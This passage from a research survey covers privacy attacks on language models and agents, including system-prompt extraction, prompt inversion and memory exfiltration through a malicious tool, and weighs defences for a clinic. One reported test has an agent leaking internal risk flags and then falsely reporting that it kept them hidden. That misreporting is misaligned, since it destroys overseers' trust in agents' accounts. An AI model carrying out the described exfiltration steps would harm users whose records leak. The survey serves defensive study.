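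*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for multi-step attacks that looks for connections between a user's successive queries. It works without access to the protected prompt or the model's answers. An attacker who spreads the queries over several accounts would presumably be harder to detect.

### Are system prompts secrets?

Some developers treat their system prompts as trade secrets. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access its tool and then prompting the tool to reveal its instructions. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Pathway argued that this was lawful reverse engineering because it had only used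 a public interface. The law firm Troutman (2025) asked whether information can still be a trade secret if the model freely reveals it.

The Pathway case ended without an answer because OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence soon settled with a third competitor, which left only its suit against Doximity.

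Security specialists assume that the prompt will leak. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. Some developers publish their prompts. xAI posts Grok's on GitHub, and the prompts for Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are in the tools' public source code.

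The two positions are compatible. A clinic could sue a competitor for copying its prompt and still design its assistant as if everyone had read it. If the prompt contains the database password, anyone who extracts the prompt gets the password. If the only safeguard is a sentence telling the model to show patients their own records, an attacker who gets around that sentence can see everyone's, so the database should check permissions itself. Publishing a prompt still helps attackers by showing them which exceptions to exploit. Li and colleagues found that injection attacks succeeded more often when extracted prompts were added to the injected instructions.

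### Reconstructing a user's prompt

A user's request can be more sensitive than the clinic's instructions, but an attacker who wants it usually can't question the model freely, as someone attacking a system prompt can. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes an attacker who sees only a single output, for example because several machines share the work of running the model and the attacker controls the last one. This attacker can't ask the model to repeat anything and has to work backwards from the output to the user's prompt, which is called prompt inversion.

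Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, do this with a second model that generates text in reverse:

1. They start the target model from each token in its vocabulary and let it continue for up to 256 tokens.
2. They reverse these sequences and train a new model on them, so that it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one.
3. They train it further on 400 real prompts and the target's answers, also reversed.
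4. They give it a new answer in reverse, and it continues backwards into the prompt.

The attacker has to query the target many times to build the reverse model, but then needs only one answer per prompt. An earlier method that also used only text needed about 64 answers per prompt. On prompts of around 25 to 30 tokens, Suhail and colleagues report exact recovery of 65% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 17% for Llama 2 7B. These figures may not be the share of prompts recovered in full, because the paper reports lower average scores, 64% and 12%, on token F1, a measure of shared tokens. An exact copy scores 100% on token F1, so the average should be at least as high as the exact recovery rate.

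Next-token probabilities reveal more than the generated text because they also show how likely other words were. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), by John Morris and colleagues, showed that these probabilities often contain enough information to reconstruct a hidden prompt. The paper considered attackers who see all the probabilities, only the highest ones, or only sampled text. Attackers who see only text can estimate the probabilities with enough queries.

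Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, made this attack cheaper and more accurate. Before choosing a token, a model summarises the text so far in a hidden state h, a list of D numbers. It gives token i the score wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is a fixed list of weights, and converts the scores of all V tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities. The conversion divides every probability by the same total, which cancels out when the attacker compares token i with the last token, V:

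log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h.

D differences of this kind generally contain all the information in h, so the attacker needs about D probabilities instead of V. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that meant about 4,600 per step instead of 100,277. Because the attacker doesn't know the weights, they recover only a transformed version of h. But the transformation is always the same, so a model trained on many examples can learn to recover prompts from the transformed version.

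An attacker can work out these probabilities even if the provider doesn't publish them all. Some interfaces report only the probability of the top token but let users raise the score of any other token. The attacker searches for the smallest increase β that makes a chosen token the most likely. If the top token has a probability of 50% before the increase and β is 3, the chosen token's original probability is 0.5 × e⁻³, or about 2.5%.

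The attack recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat using probabilities from up to 64 steps, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. It recovered 33% from a version of Llama 3. These prompts resembled the ones in the attacker's training data. The rate for Llama 2 Chat fell to 13% on a different set of conversational requests, which are probably closer to what patients write. Providers can block this attack by withholding probabilities and score adjustments, but attackers can still attempt the weaker kind of inversion using the text of the answer.

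An attacker who can read a model's internal values is in the strongest position. Suhail and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nikolaou and colleagues showing that the exact input can be reconstructed from those values. A clinic that splits the running of a model across outside machines would therefore have to trust every machine's operator, including those who never receive the prompt as text.

### What an agent's browsing reveals

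An agent that searches the web can expose a request to someone who sees neither the prompt nor the answer. Jeong and colleagues tested this with a network observer, who sees which domains the agent contacts but not the full addresses or the pages. The observer gives a language model five domain lists, each with the prompt that produced it, and has the model guess the prompt behind a new list.

The researchers tested 20 prompts from each of three public collections and had GPT-4 rate the guesses from 0 to 1. In the main test, the guesses averaged 0.77 for the user's goal, 0.735 for the type of source and 0.52 for the specific subject. An observer might learn that someone is comparing medical treatments, but would be less likely to learn which condition they treat. A rating of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of prompts were recovered, and the goal rating was 0.345 even when the observer saw only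 2% of the domains. Two other agents leaked less, with goal ratings of 0.54 and 0.565. Knowing when the agent visited each domain didn't consistently improve the guesses.

The researchers also tested whether an observer could learn about the user. They took fictional people from an existing data set, which lists 32 traits for each, and simulated a week of requests that reflected five of those traits. The observer typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, and at most 19. Health insurance scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90. Some of these scores might have been nearly as high without the browsing data, since guessing that someone isn't a veteran is usually right.

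The researchers tried two kinds of defence. In the first, the agent also researches decoy questions. Five decoys reduced the goal rating from 0.77 to 0.565 but required extra traffic and computation. Decoys from an invented person with conflicting traits lowered the median score for work-related traits by 24% but had no effect on the score for behavioural traits.

The second defence is to visit fewer sites. In a test with only 10% of the domains, the goal rating fell to 0.61, while a language model rated the agent's reports almost as highly as before (8.54, against 8.55). Many of the visits therefore exposed the user without improving the result. The whole experiment assumed that the user had no virtual private network (VPN) or encrypted domain lookups. A VPN would hide the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN's operator could see them.

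### Hiding the prompt from the host

The company that runs the model normally sees every prompt. Three techniques can prevent this:

- **Homomorphic encryption** lets the host compute on encrypted text and return an encrypted answer that only the user can open. It is far slower than ordinary computation, because the host has to build every step of the model from operations that work on encrypted numbers.
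- **Secure multi-party computation** splits each number x into random-looking parts, such as r and x − r, and gives them to different servers. The servers can add numbers separately but have to exchange messages to multiply them, which makes large models slow. The prompt stays private only if the servers don't pool their parts.
- **Secure hardware** decrypts the prompt inside a sealed area of the processor that the host's own software cannot read. It is much faster than the other two, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the chip.

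Researchers have begun to adapt these techniques to agents. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) mentions PrivacyAsst, which uses homomorphic encryption to conceal users' inputs to a tool-calling agent.

None of these methods stops a model from repeating its prompt to a patient who asks, because they are designed to produce the same answer as ordinary computation. A browsing agent also has to contact the same websites, so an internet provider could still see the same list of domains.

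## Agent memory and past conversations, 2025 to 2026

### Which leak matters most

By 2025, some researchers thought their field had focused too much on training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of leak they studied. They found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection of chats, and less than 8% with anything else, including leaks through agents. The 92% combines two topics, so it doesn't show how much of the work was on memorization alone, and the number of papers on a leak is weak evidence of how much harm it does.

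*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, covers leaks from memory but leaves out attacks on a model's internals because these don't become fundamentally worse when the model is part of an agent. *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, by contrast, lists leaks of training data among the privacy threats to agents.

Kim and colleagues have a point, since giving a model tools adds nothing to its weights, but an old risk can still be serious. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on patient notes, the model could leak them whether it runs as a chatbot or an agent. Leaks of live data are a bigger concern for a clinic that uses an ordinary public model, because its patients' files were probably never in the training set.

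Mireshghallah and Li found that by September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all training models on consumers' conversations by default, though some paid and business plans were exempt.

### How an agent remembers

An agent's long-term memory is a database outside the model. It works in a cycle:

1. **Write.** After a task or conversation, the software saves a record, such as the user's request and the agent's solution, or a summary of what the user said.
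2. **Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, the software compares it with the stored records and picks the k most similar, where k is often between 3 and 6.
3. **Respond.** The software puts those k records into the model's input, along with the system prompt and the new request. The model then writes an answer or calls a tool.

The model can copy the retrieved records as easily as it can copy its system prompt. An attacker therefore has to get the software to retrieve the right records and get the agent to output them where the attacker can see them.

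### Taking other users' records

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack that needs only black-box access. The attacker asks the agent for the past requests it has just retrieved, in a form that the agent normally produces. For example, a shopping agent that can only search and click can type the stored requests into the shop's search box.

The researchers tested two agents running on GPT-4o, each with 200 records in memory. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code, and RAP shops online. GPT-4 wrote 30 attack queries for each agent, with these results:

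| | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Records retrieved per query | 4 | 3 |
| Different records retrieved in total | 55 | 27 |
| Past user requests recovered | 50 | 26 |
| Share of memory recovered | 25% | 13% |

The attack extracted nearly everything the agents retrieved. Its main limit was that different queries kept retrieving the same records. When the researchers enlarged EHRAgent's memory from 50 records to 500, the number of requests recovered rose from 31 to 59, but the share fell from 62% to about 12%. EHRAgent ranks records by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers had it compare meanings instead, the attack recovered 20 requests rather than 50.

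MEXTRA worked because all users of each agent shared one memory. If a clinic's agent keeps a separate memory for each patient, one patient's query can't retrieve another patient's records.

Newer models also resist MEXTRA better, although they remain vulnerable to other attacks. In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) placed secrets such as bank account numbers and phone passwords in the context of several models. Within five attempts, MEXTRA's queries recovered 53.75% of the secrets from GPT-5.4 and none from Claude Opus 4.6. Their own attack, also called SPORE, had a success rate of 93.93% on GPT-5.4 and 80.18% on Claude Opus 4.6. They counted an attack as successful if it narrowed the secret to at most 20 candidates, which is enough to break into an account that allows 20 guesses but not one that locks after three. Because the secret was already in the model's input, the results don't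 show how easily an attacker could find it in a large memory.

### Taking a user's own records through a tool

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, found a way around separate memories. Confusingly, they also named their attack SPORE, but it is unrelated to the one by Cui's team. The attacker runs a tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a weather or booking service. Agents often include facts from memory when they call a tool, so a booking service might receive a patient's symptoms along with the requested date. A malicious tool can exploit this to collect much more:

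1. The tool's first reply contains an instruction to keep calling the tool and to pass along whatever the agent has retrieved. The instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory, which holds the current conversation.
2. Each later reply contains only a topic. The software retrieves the user's records on that topic, and the agent sends them to the tool. The tool chooses topics far from those it has already covered.
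3. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool plants text that can restart the process later.

Keeping the instruction separate from the topics makes retrieval more precise. In July 2026, the researchers reported results for an agent that ran on GPT-5-mini and had 200 medical conversations in its memory:

| How often the user triggers the tool | Records recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% |
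| 20 times, each followed by ordinary questions in the same session | 47.0% |
| Once, followed by ordinary questions in the same session | 14.0% |
| Once, followed by 200 routine questions in new sessions | 76.5% |

The best earlier method, which the researchers adapted to work through a tool, recovered 30.0% in the first setting. The last row is the most worrying because a single call to the tool could expose most of a user's records over the following weeks. However, the researchers chose routine questions that resembled the planted text. With less similar questions, the attack recovered 42.0%.

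Most of these tests used agents that the researchers had built. On two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, the attack recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. Users might also notice that something was wrong, because in the first setting the agent answered only 61.5% of their questions properly.

The researchers tried two defences in the first setting. A filter that used a language model to look for malicious instructions in the tool's replies reduced the recovery rate from 80.0% to 54.0%, and an instruction not to send out private data reduced it to 32.5%. They recommend that the software, rather than the model, should limit each tool to the kinds of record it needs. The clinic's calendar, for example, doesn't need a patient's medication history.

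### Inferring a profile from an agent's choices

An attacker can learn about a user even if the agent never reveals a stored record. Many agents condense past conversations into a profile that guides later decisions. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack that reconstructs parts of this profile by making ordinary requests. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with on the user's behalf, such as a colleague or a service provider.

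UMPeek looks for choices the agent makes that the request did not specify. If the attacker asks for a restaurant and the agent suggests only vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian, or the agent may have picked popular restaurants nearby. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, then tries a different task, such as ordering catering. It accepts an explanation only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

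The researchers tested the UMPeek attack on four collections of tasks and three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of guesses that are correct with the share of true facts found, and is 1 for a perfect result. UMPeek scored 0.619, against 0.100 for the best of seven other attacks. On a smaller set of tests, it scored 0.651 when it chose each question in light of earlier answers, and 0.281 when it asked roughly as many questions in a fixed order.

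The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with an average score of 0.500 after at most three requests. The researchers tested each service with 20 invented facts, after checking that it had stored them, so the score doesn't show how much of a real person's profile an attacker could recover.

This attack is hard to stop because the choices that reveal the profile are often the ones that make the profile useful. The strongest of three defences compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It lowered the attack's average F1 to 0.187, but the agent also performed worse. On one set of tasks, the agent scored 0.482, compared with 0.664 and 0.682 under the two weaker defences.

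### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also disclose private data during routine work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The test covered 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. The private data was in files, emails and databases, so the test measured how agents handle information in general rather than how well they protect their memory.

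Each institute built its own version of the tasks and ran three unnamed models ten times on each. A language model judged every run against a list of specific questions, such as whether an email contained a password. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The models met 80.0% to 100% of the individual safety criteria. Most failed runs therefore contained a few mistakes, though one mistake can expose a patient's information.

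Agents that completed a task correctly did not always handle data safely. In one task, a customer asked about a late delivery and pressed for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's version, two models met every criterion for correctness, but none of their runs was fully safe. The customer's persistence makes this task a mild attack, although the institutes describe the whole test as non-adversarial. In a refund task, one agent noted in its reasoning that the customer must not see the company's internal risk flags. It then sent the flags to the customer and reported that it had kept them hidden.

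The clinic can't rely on an agent's own account of what it disclosed. It has to check the emails and tool calls themselves.

### Storing less and deleting every copy

One defence is to store less text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted canaries in 500 chat histories and compared three ways of saving them. They measured how often the agent answered questions about the user correctly (recall) and how many canaries an attacker could recover word for word:

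| What the memory stores | Gemma 3 12B: recall | Gemma 3 12B: canaries recovered | GPT-4o-mini: recall | GPT-4o-mini: canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Key facts | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| One-sentence summary | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Storing key facts instead of raw text cut canary recovery by about 60% on both models and reduced recall only slightly. Retrieving more records per request helped both the user and the attacker when the memory held raw text, but made no difference to the attacker when it held only summaries.

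The benefit is probably smaller for the information that patients care about most, because a good summary keeps key facts such as a diagnosis, while it can leave out a canary without losing anything useful. UMPeek also shows that an attacker can recover the meaning of a record after its original wording is gone.

Summaries also make deletion harder. In a smaller test with 50 histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the raw record containing a canary but kept the summary. With key-fact storage, the attacker still recovered the canary in about 20% of cases, no less often than when nothing was deleted. Recovery fell to zero when the system also rewrote the summary from the cleaned text, removed the affected part of the summary, or redacted the canary. The researchers checked only for exact copies, so a paraphrase of a deleted fact could have survived undetected.

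If a patient asks the clinic to forget a conversation, the clinic has to find everything the software derived from it. It may also have to ask its provider about other copies. Mireshghallah and Li note that in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' chats, even those the users had deleted.

### Why differential privacy fits poorly

An agent remembers a patient's allergy so that it will change the answers, which is exactly what differential privacy (DP) limits. Suppose the memory records which one of ten drugs a patient is allergic to, and the agent names the right drug with the same probability p whichever it is. At ε = 1, changing the record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72 (if δ is negligible). The agent must therefore also name each of the nine wrong drugs with a probability of at least p/2.72. All ten probabilities can add up to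 no more than 1, so

p ≤ 1 / (1 + 9/2.72) ≈ 23%.

An agent that named the wrong drug three times out of four would be dangerous. Naming the right drug 95% of the time would require an ε of about 5.1 for a single answer. Differential privacy is better suited to patterns across many patients, such as which appointment times people tend to miss. The clinic needs to control who receives exact facts about an individual patient.

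### Controlling where information goes

Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data, carrying the labels along as the data moves and enforcing rules based on them (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, 2026). It can also make specified exceptions, called declassification. The clinic might label a test result as open only to the patient and her doctor. If the agent uses the result in a draft email to her insurer, the software blocks the email unless she has agreed to share the result.

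Language models complicate this because they mix text from many sources in one input, so it is hard to tell which source influenced which part of the output. The cautious solution is to give the output every label in the input, but then the agent can soon share almost nothing. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of a session containing a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. With a single label for the whole session, the system would have to treat the harmless preference as both secret and untrustworthy. AgentKernel labels each item in memory separately, so the agent can still use the preference freely.

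The labels also have to last as long as the memory does. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that Fides, an earlier system, erases its labels at the end of each run. MemLineage attaches labels to the memory entries, so they still apply when the agent retrieves an entry weeks later.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlowSeal, the defence with the best test results. FlowSeal labels sensitive records by source, and a program outside the language model checks every attempt to write or share something. Where simple rules aren't enough, a separate call to a language model compares the proposed output with the protected records. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly. Across eight attacks, FlowSeal limited leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on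 ordinary tasks, close to the best competing defence's 75.9%.

Shim and colleagues assumed that every tool was trustworthy, and they excluded prompt injection and side channels. Their results therefore don't show whether FlowSeal would stop the malicious tool in Gao's attack. FlowSeal also wouldn't hide an agent's browsing from a network observer.

Of the protections Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed, only information-flow control covers both leaks that arise from combining harmless-looking pieces of data and inferences that build up over several sessions. The approach can cover both in principle, but UMPeek suggests that inferences across sessions will be hard to prevent in practice, since each of the agent's choices may look harmless by itself.

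### What the tests miss

Each existing benchmark covers only part of the problem. Shim and colleagues' list includes AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents use more personal data than a task requires, and CIMemories, which tests whether agents bring up stored facts in the wrong context. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that runs an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. A clinic, for example, can't use current tests to find out whether an agent that protects the facts in its memory will still put them into a database query or a message to another agent.

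In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to agents with memory, systems that retrieve documents and agents that use tools. Memory leaked almost completely, while document retrieval leaked often but usually only in part. Leakage through tools depended heavily on what the attacker could see and on the model's provider. The researchers also found that counting only exact copies misses leaks that convey the same meaning in other words, which is how a patient's diagnosis would probably leak.

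Results can also depend on who builds the test. Singapore and South Korea used the same models and agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria. On the six tasks Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 35.0% in South Korea's.
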